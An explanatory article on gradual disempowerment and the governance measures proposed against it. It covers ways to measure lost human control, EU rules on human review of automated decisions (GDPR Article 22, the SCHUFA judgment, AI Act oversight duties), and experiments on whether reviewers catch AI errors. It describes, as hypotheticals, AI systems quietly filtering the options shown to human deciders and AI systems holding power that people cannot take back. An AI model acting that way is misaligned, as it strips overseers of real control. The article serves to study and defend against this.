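# Governance responses to the gradual loss of human control over institutions that run on AI

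## Gradual loss of control and the remedies proposed

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a coordinated takeover. A welfare agency lets software decide claims, a bank lets it set credit limits, and a ministry lets it draft rules, each for a sensible reason such as lower cost, faster work or fewer mistakes. Over some years, these steps together may leave people unable to change what the institutions around them do, even if they keep their offices and their votes.

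*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented the idea in the form most people now discuss. Its six authors first circulated the paper in January 2025. That July, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published it as a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment. The idea had reached general audiences by October 2026, when CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) that researchers believe the time to prepare for it is now.

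The remedies are much less developed than the diagnosis. Most of the measures governments and companies have tried so far require a person to take part in the decision, let outsiders inspect the system, or limit what the system may do. All three concern delegation, which is giving an AI system the authority to decide or act for an institution.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions broadly serve people. As the careers charity 80,000 Hours acknowledges in *Gradual disempowerment*, its account of the argument, economies and governments also produce wars and pollution. But over the long run, the human population, incomes and lifespans have all grown.

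Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions in check partly through explicit control, meaning deliberate acts such as votes, orders, lawsuits and decisions to buy from somebody else. People also have influence that nobody designed, because institutions can't run without them. Governments need taxpayers with incomes, armies need soldiers who will fight, companies need staff, and ministries need officials, who can stall, resign or call a journalist. An institution that depends on people in this way has to keep them alive, trained and more or less willing, whether or not anyone at the top cares about them.

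AI that does the same work more cheaply or better takes that second kind of influence away. Consider a state that lives mainly on taxes on wages. Its treasury suffers if workers fall ill or go on strike, so even a cynical finance minister has reasons to pay for hospitals and to listen to unions. Now suppose the same state draws most of its revenue from taxes on the profits of a few AI companies. A strike by the citizens costs the treasury next to nothing. If AI systems also do the work of the tax office and much of the work of the police, then the officials who might have refused a bad order have gone too. The constitution hasn't changed and elections still take place, but the people who run the state have lost most of their practical reasons to care how the elections turn out for ordinary voters. (Political scientists have long made a similar point about states that live on oil.)

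The strength of this argument depends on how much of people's present influence comes from votes and how much from being useful, and nobody has a good way to separate the two. Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument. Employers don't need their labour, yet in many democracies they do rather well because they vote. But those states still depend on the work of the pensioners' children, and expect today's workers to become pensioners in turn. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost nobody's work matters.

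Institutions keep handing control to AI because holding back puts them at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The firm sees this as success rather than disempowerment, and its competitors copy it. Later in the scenario, a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they don't understand the software behind a public service well enough to alter it safely. All of this could happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or disobeying. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system faithful to its operator's intentions won't be enough. A perfectly obedient system that pursues a company's targets harder than any human staff could will also amplify any flaws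 in those targets.

Losses in one area then add to losses in another. Money buys political influence and shapes what people read and watch, which in turn changes how they vote and what they buy. So people who have lost economic influence can't count on politics to win it back, because they are losing political influence too.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this process accumulated delegation and considers it permanent once people have lost real influence over consequential decisions and have no realistic means of getting it back. The second condition is harder to meet, but Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), gives several reasons why it might hold. AI systems that had ended up in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to take it, and removing the systems from thousands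 of procedures at once would be slow and very costly. The loss of skills and the cost of removal seem the strongest reasons, because they require no assumption about what AI systems would want. Organisations already face milder versions of both when they replace old payroll systems. Some critics doubt that the process is likely or that it would be bad, but keeping the means to reverse it makes sense even without certainty on either point.

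### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups: measuring the loss of control, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems.

Measurement comes first because a process made of small, reasonable steps is hard to notice. In the most developed proposal, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever the others want. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would stop being decisive if it lost any member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

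For example, suppose five officials decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three. If voting AI systems replace two of the officials, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people. Replacing a third official looks like the same kind of change, but it leaves no all-human coalition and lets the three AI systems decide any question by themselves. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state as a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, which is one reason to record who is in each coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

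AI systems can also gain power without casting votes. People may stop taking part in a decision, or an AI system may choose which options reach them. Moon and Boudreaux call the latter agenda control. It is the hardest to notice because people still vote but aren't told which options were left out, so counting the people on a committee would not reveal it.

RAND's Boudreaux suggests simpler signs for everyday use: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of tasks the system handles. The trend matters more than any single reading. The override rate is hard to interpret, because a fall from ten per cent to one per cent may mean that the system has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. To find out which, somebody has to give the reviewers cases with known errors or independently check a sample of decisions.

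The most familiar group of remedies limits AI's influence. It includes laws that require human oversight of important decisions, social norms that favour human agency, and progressive taxes on the revenue that AI generates. The taxes return some of that revenue to people who no longer earn money through work, and can also pay to keep people in roles where a purely commercial employer would replace them.

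Measures in the third group try to strengthen people rather than change the AI systems. They include more robust democratic procedures, requirements that AI systems stay understandable to the people who depend on them, and AI delegates. A delegate acts for an individual, knows that person's interests well, and can keep pace with the other AI systems it deals with. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) makes the strongest case for delegates in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*. Greenblatt argues that most of the problem would go away if everyone had a loyal and competitive representative early enough. People could invest as shrewdly as big institutions do, and would learn in time if shareholders were losing control of a company. To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to give outside firms deep enough access to retrain the companies'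 models, so that those firms could compete to offer the version most faithful to its user.

Kulveit is unconvinced by delegates, although the 2025 position paper also recommends them. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) points out that companies and states will have representatives too, and will be able to pay for far more computing power. At present a person who sues a large corporation faces a better legal team, but both sides think with human brains, and a clever individual sometimes wins. A contest between a cheap model and the most expensive one on the market would be less even. Company systems can also share information and act as one, while millions of personal delegates with different instructions struggle to coordinate. Kulveit admits that this is a bet, and would like a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcomes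 that the parties can reach. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargain with one another, but had to cut them back to almost nothing for lack of funding. In a reply to Greenblatt's post, a commenter asks what a delegate would bargain with on behalf of someone whose labour nobody wants. Presumably it would have the person's vote and savings. Delegates therefore look like a way of using existing power well, but they don't obviously create any, so they would have to arrive while people still have some.

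The last group, aligning whole systems, is more a research programme than a remedy. Researchers hope to learn how an entire economy or state, with all its people and AI systems, can keep serving human interests, not just how one model can follow its instructions. Kulveit's best guess is that people will need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. No one has said in detail how to build such a state or keep it serving that purpose.

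### Why limits may only buy time

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed remedies are weak, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control. Their warnings about limits on AI matter most here, because legislators usually propose limits.

The more a limit makes people give up, the more they gain by getting around it. A law might require a lender to have a person approve every loan. While the software is mediocre, the lender loses almost nothing, because a sensible lender would want a person there anyway. Once the software judges loans better than the staff do, the lender has to pay staff it would otherwise not need, wait longer for decisions, and accept worse ones when the staff wrongly overrule the software. These losses grow as the software improves. The lender can reduce them without breaking the law by hiring the cheapest approvers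 it can find and giving them a minute per file. The result is nominal review, in which human approval exists on paper but almost never changes the outcome.

Limits also fail if few countries adopt them. Businesses move to countries without limits, or stay and lose customers to firms there, and the countries with limits come under pressure to drop them. The pressure is worse between states, because a government that keeps slow human decisions in its army or intelligence services has to trust its rivals to do the same.

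For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits as probably stopgaps. How useful a stopgap is depends on what people do with the time it gives them. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations should regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which means maintaining the necessary expertise and procedures. A rule that keeps skilled loan officers in practice preserves that ability far better than one that only keeps people clicking "approve".

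Many remedies, not only limits, can shift the burden from one institution to another, and redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the government taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. That replaces the lost money, but people who used to have an employer, a trade and perhaps the option of changing either now depend on a single payer, a state that no longer needs their work or their taxes. If that state also runs on AI, people's whole security depends on the institution whose good behaviour was already in doubt. Redistribution may still be the right policy, since many people could otherwise have no income at all. But it isn't enough on its own, because the more the government redistributes, the more depends on citizens keeping real control over it.

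### The levers, and what to ask of them

In practice the remedies that lawmakers and regulators can write into a rule take a handful of forms.

When a human is in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Lawmakers sometimes blur the two, but if a loan officer in the loop goes home, lending stops, and if the officer is only on the loop, loans keep going out. An inattentive person in the loop therefore causes a queue that somebody will complain about, unless the person approves everything unread, while inattention on the loop has no visible effect.

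Both arrangements need time. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. It argues that most governance frameworks assume people can trace, review and correct a decision, which they cannot do when an agent acts faster than they can follow. The paper proposes continuous oversight while the system runs, in addition to checks before launch and after accidents. At high speed, though, this oversight must itself be largely automatic, so someone has to oversee it as well.

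An audit right is a legal power for someone outside an institution to inspect its AI systems, records or practices. An auditor usually reviews many decisions together after the fact, which suits a gradual process because a pattern across ten thousand files may be invisible in any one of them. An audit can't stop anything unless someone with authority acts on the findings. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These would provide a method for such inspections, but not the legal right to carry them out.

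A preset limit is a bound on what an automated system may do, fixed in advance and enforced without a human decision at the time. One example is a daily spending cap on a purchasing system. Such a limit works however fast the system acts and isn't subject to fatigue, but it only guards against dangers its designers thought of.

None of these measures restores the influence that people had because institutions needed them. A legally required signature comes closest, because it makes the institution need a person again, but only for the signature. Whether the signer has any influence depends mostly on who can refuse, what they see, and what consequences they face for refusing.

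The proposed remedies fit closely with what regulators now ask for. A 2025 paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) examined how the effectiveness of human oversight of automated decision-making depends on the way an organisation sets it up. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises the conditions: operators must be able to step in and override the system, must have the information to understand and evaluate its decisions, and must be free to act without fear of repercussions. A checklist that the EDPS issued in May 2026 calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high.

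The power to reject a decision depends partly on law and partly on workload. A clerk who has full authority to reject decisions but must get through two hundred in a morning can't reject many of them. An audit provides this power only if the auditor or someone who reads the report can force a change. Whoever sets a limit in advance has already rejected any decision that would exceed it, so it matters who can raise the limit and how easily they can do so unnoticed.

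Human oversight depends partly on what reviewers see, including whether the software explains its recommendations. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation has little to disagree with, but one who sees a persuasive but wrong explanation may be worse off. Experiments on whether people catch AI errors give little reassurance that reviewers would notice the mistake. What reviewers see also depends on who controls the agenda. A minister who picks freely among three options has less power than it seems if an AI system has already discarded nine others.

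The burden on an official who overrides an AI system is the easiest thing to leave out of a statute, and the thing that more capable AI changes most. The official has to write a justification, falls behind on the day's targets, and takes the blame if the override turns out badly. Agreeing with the system avoids all of this and lets the official blame the software afterwards. As the software improves, overrides will turn out badly more often and be harder to defend to a manager. A careful official will therefore use the power to refuse less and less, even if the law leaves that power unchanged.

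## The European Union's right to human review

The European Union has the most developed law on human review, set out in two statutes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to have software alone make certain decisions about them. The AI Act of 2024, which is closer to product safety law, requires companies that build or use risky AI systems to make sure a person can oversee those systems. Both laws can apply to the same decision, such as the refusal of a loan.

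### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 is worded as an individual right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a general prohibition, so a company has to comply even if nobody complains.

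A company may still leave such a decision to software, but only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. This is the right to human review in the strict sense. The review happens after the software has decided, and only if the person asks, so it does little for people who never read the notice telling them that software decides.

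A bank can try to avoid these requirements by adding a person to the process. If a clerk looks at a score and presses "refuse", the bank can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated, so it needs no exception and owes the applicant no human review. Data protection authorities reply that a token gesture doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority to change the result. But the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it remains unclear how much involvement is enough, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person made the decision. A refusal letter doesn't show how long the clerk spent on the file.

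### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA sells banks and other businesses a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. To calculate it, the agency places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has.

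A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it wouldn't disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost in June 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

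The Wiesbaden court had noticed that if SCHUFA was right, nobody could give OQ the explanation that the GDPR promises. Only the lender would have taken a decision, and it didn't have the information that SCHUFA held.

The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which settled the second condition. On the third, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low, so the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

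The CJEU still had to decide whether a score could count as a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. The court also reasoned that if only the lender's final act counted, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another approve or refuse the loan.

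When lenders rely on a score this heavily, producing it is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided such an exception. That court already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

The judgment makes the role of the lender's clerk largely irrelevant. The CJEU relied on how regularly refusals followed low scores, and didn't examine how long anyone had looked at the file or whether that person could have approved the loan. This is a better test than whether a person was involved, and it should catch more cases as software improves, because lenders will follow a more accurate score more often.

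The test still has weaknesses. The CJEU named no percentage at which reliance becomes decisive, so a lender that departs from the score in one case in ten can argue that its reliance isn't decisive. Applicants also can't count other people's refusals, so someone with access to the lender's records has to do it. And a company that falls under Article 22 can keep using software if it has an exception, which a contract or a consent form may supply, and someone to handle objections.

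### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU safety laws cover. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, for example in schools, recruitment or public benefits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

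Article 14(1) requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 14(2)). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting (Article 14(3)). The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

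The fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
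- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Under clause (d) of Article 14, a loan officer can overrule the software in a single case, for example by approving an applicant against its recommendation. Clause (e) covers stopping the whole system, a power that a bank would probably reserve for a manager. Even a manager will hesitate to use it if the bank can no longer lend without the system. Article 14 requires that the system can be halted safely, but it doesn't require the bank to keep enough trained staff to continue lending by hand.

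Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A human on the loop, who watches and can step in, will usually satisfy it. The exception is the fifth paragraph, which covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance from their faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The checks must be separate because a second checker who knows the first one's answer adds little, though both still start from the same match. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though these are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

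The deployer's main duty, set out in Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Requiring authority and support addresses the problem of the clerk who can in theory overrule the system but has no time to. However, the Act doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have for each file, or protect an officer whose overrides turn out badly.

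### One refused loan

Suppose the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply, and a software company sells a bank an AI system for scoring loan applicants. The system recommends refusing someone a €15,000 car loan.

By then, the software company has done most of its work. It has documented the system's accuracy, overall and for particular groups of people, and made sure that the system keeps records. Its screen must let a loan officer understand the score and reject it, and the company must take some step to keep the officer alert to automation bias. Before first using the system, the bank assessed its effects on fundamental rights. It has also chosen and trained the officer, and it tells applicants that it uses AI. The officer may approve the loan despite the score, but no rule requires the officer to disagree with a set number of recommendations.

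The applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the refusal. The right to have another person review the application comes from the GDPR, if it applies, not from the AI Act. If the bank's officers refuse nearly everyone whose score is too low, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the refusal counts as automated, and the bank then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand human intervention.

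Laux and Ruschemeier stress that a provider and a bank may fulfil every oversight duty in the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under the GDPR, because the Act's duties concern design and staffing, while the CJEU considered what determines the result in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier also think SCHUFA's own scoring probably isn't an "AI system" as the Act defines one, which would leave only the GDPR to govern it.

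Even an applicant who gets a human reviewer may get only a superficial review, because Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case or to see anything beyond the score. The bank could assign the case to a close colleague of the person who first handled it, with the same information and the same targets.

### Why the automation bias duty is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier found very little explanation for this in the drafting history. An opinion of the European Parliament had warned that a human in the loop isn't feasible in every case, and that people who leave tasks to AI miss chances to practise their own skills. The Act's final preamble contains no such warning, although the loss of skills is one of the main reasons delegation may be hard to reverse.

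The duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls expressly on providers, who control only some of its causes. Providers design the screen and write the instructions, but how much people defer to a machine also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether anyone holds the overseer to account, which are mostly up to the deployer. A provider can display a warning, but it can't prevent a bank from giving the officer two hundred files. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should be read to include awareness of automation bias, so that deployers share the duty. This reading is plausible, but the Act doesn't state it.

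Awareness is also a state of mind, and Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that a provider does enough to create it by putting a warning in the manual. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider who never checks whether the warning works cannot know whether the oversight is effective. A breach can bring a substantial fine, but the regulator would first have to show that something had gone wrong.

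A single bad decision won't reveal automation bias, because the officer may have read the file carefully and agreed with the software. Psychologists usually detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, but repeating a bank's lending as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and when each decision was time-stamped. The time stamps look especially useful, because three hundred refusals confirmed in an hour would clearly show that the officer hadn't reviewed them carefully. Banks could respond by making officers wait thirty seconds before they can confirm a decision, so inspectors would need other evidence as well.

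It is also hard to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the list breaks the rule by one candidate. The employer may still consider the list fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. An overseer who approves the list could be showing automation bias or exercising judgement.

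A provider that fears a fine might also design the software to make overseers doubt it. The overseers would then reject some good recommendations, which would hurt the bank and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may amount to a choice to tolerate human mistakes so long as power doesn't shift to the machine. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment has more reason to like that choice than a bank that pays for the mistakes.

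Some systems escape the duty altogether. A provider can decide for itself, before launch, that a system on the list of high-risk uses poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system looks for patterns in assessments people have already completed, and isn't meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. (The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so it wouldn't help a company that scores loan applicants.)

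They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to cover deployers as well. Ideally, somebody would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, as researchers already do in experiments on overseers, but they doubt lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. For a large lender whose software handles a million applications, the cost per decision would be tiny.

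### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

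According to the regulation's preamble, the causes were late standards and late authorities. A harmonised standard turns a general duty such as "effective oversight" into technical specifications, and a company that follows it can presume it complies with the law. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, but companies still couldn't rely on them more than three years later. Several of the national bodies responsible for supervising the rules were also late.

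The case for delay is that companies would have had to guess what the rules meant, pay to comply with that guess, and perhaps pay again once the standards arrived. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the rules differently. In its June announcement, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament said that the changes would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The Commission had originally wanted the rules to start once standards and other support were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fixed dates prevent slow standards bodies from holding up the law indefinitely. But if the standards are late again in 2027, companies could make the same argument for another delay.

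In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment from a business perspective, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gave itself more time without fixing this. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups object that the EU's wider deregulation drive goes too far, while industry finds it too slow.

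The lack of technical standards is a weaker reason to delay rules on human oversight than rules on, say, measuring accuracy. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to give its loan officers the power to overrule the software and the time to read a file. Deployers depend on providers for instructions, but lawmakers could have postponed the providers' design duties and kept the deployers' staffing duty on its original date.

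The treatment of existing systems may matter more than the sixteen-month delay. If a system is on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. A bank could install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act's oversight duties, as long as the design stays much the same. Frequent updates will eventually bring many systems under the rules, but the exemption rewards companies for releasing products early and then not changing them. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so a welfare agency has almost four years to build its procedures around AI before the oversight duties are certain to apply.

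The amendment also softens a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure sufficient "AI literacy" among the people who work with their systems. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but that requirement also won't apply until the new dates.

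### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In the meantime, loan applicants have to rely mainly on Article 22, which the Commission has also proposed changing. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The contract clause probably matters more than the new framing, because almost any lender could use it.

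The change may not become law. An early Council draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, a move EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still had none four days later, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22 stays as it is until the two agree on a text.

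The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, has loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions, provided that the company tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Act also defines "solely automated" more directly than EU law does, as having no meaningful human involvement, and lets ministers make regulations about what is meaningful. A British lender therefore has little reason to pay clerks to sign off on refusals without reading the files, because it can automate the decisions openly and keep a few staff for applicants who object.

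## Tests of whether people catch AI errors

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer can't tell when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether recruiters, bankers, doctors and programmers can tell, and most of the results are discouraging. Some people follow bad advice, which is the automation bias that the AI Act warns about, but others ignore good advice that would have earned them money.

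### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending, two uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

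The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used the applicants' gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI's recommendations, and a third had the generic AI's. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they picked had performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that it wouldn't.

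The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but neither influenced them much. Even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the recommendations of either version. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's own summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the later summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that the overseers usually did what the AI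 recommended.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. So an influence too weak to notice in any one person's choices reversed the direction of discrimination across the group. An inspector who looked only at how often these reviewers overrode the software would have concluded that they were judging independently.

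The warning about discrimination made no visible difference, which casts doubt on the AI Act's idea that overseers should be aware of their bias. But the participants were playing for a few euros and didn't have to answer to an employer or a rejected applicant. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. It is hard to see how anyone could learn when to distrust a system without that feedback.

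Other experiments have found far more deference. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped only partly.

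The difference may be that a recruiter already has opinions about applicants to compare with the software's output, whereas someone who has no idea of the answer has nothing to compare it with. If that's right, people will defer to AI more as institutions give it harder work.

Who does the reviewing also matters. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on facial recognition research led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado. People vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart, and the algorithms performed about as well as the higher-scoring people. An average reviewer may therefore be worse at the task than the system they are checking. The AI Act's requirement that two competent people verify a face match would be a stronger safeguard if "competent" included passing a test of how well they tell faces apart.

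### Doctors without the software

Reviewers also need to remain able to do the work without AI. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths in the video as a doctor examines the bowel. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

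The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* reports figures from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. The study compared only examinations that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). With samples of this size, the true fall could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

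This was an observational study with no random assignment of doctors or patients, so the software may not have caused the fall. Three months is short enough for the season or a change in the mix of patients to matter. If doctors preferred to use the AI on patients who seemed likelier to have growths, they would have found fewer growths in the unaided examinations even with no loss of skill. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but the review found no other study that directly tested clinicians for loss of skill.

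A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with the software, then fell to 36.3 without it. For the six experienced doctors it changed little, from 28.3 per cent to 26.7 and then 27.2. Neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

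The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Thirteen doctors is a small sample, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, which is close to the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software.

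The Polish situation is more relevant to human oversight, because a reviewer works beside the software every day and needs independent judgement while doing so. Recovering that judgement months after the software is gone would be too late. The Norwegian result is mildly encouraging for an institution that wants to be able to return to human decisions. But every doctor in that trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and the Polish doctors were experienced too. Neither study is much evidence about people who learn the job with AI from their first day, and such people may be most of the staff in ten years.

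Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no tools for doing so, and that long use wears down the critical thinking that checking requires. They want developers to take the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of the agent. Their position paper reports no new test, but other researchers had already collected a good deal of data on how programmers oversee their agents.

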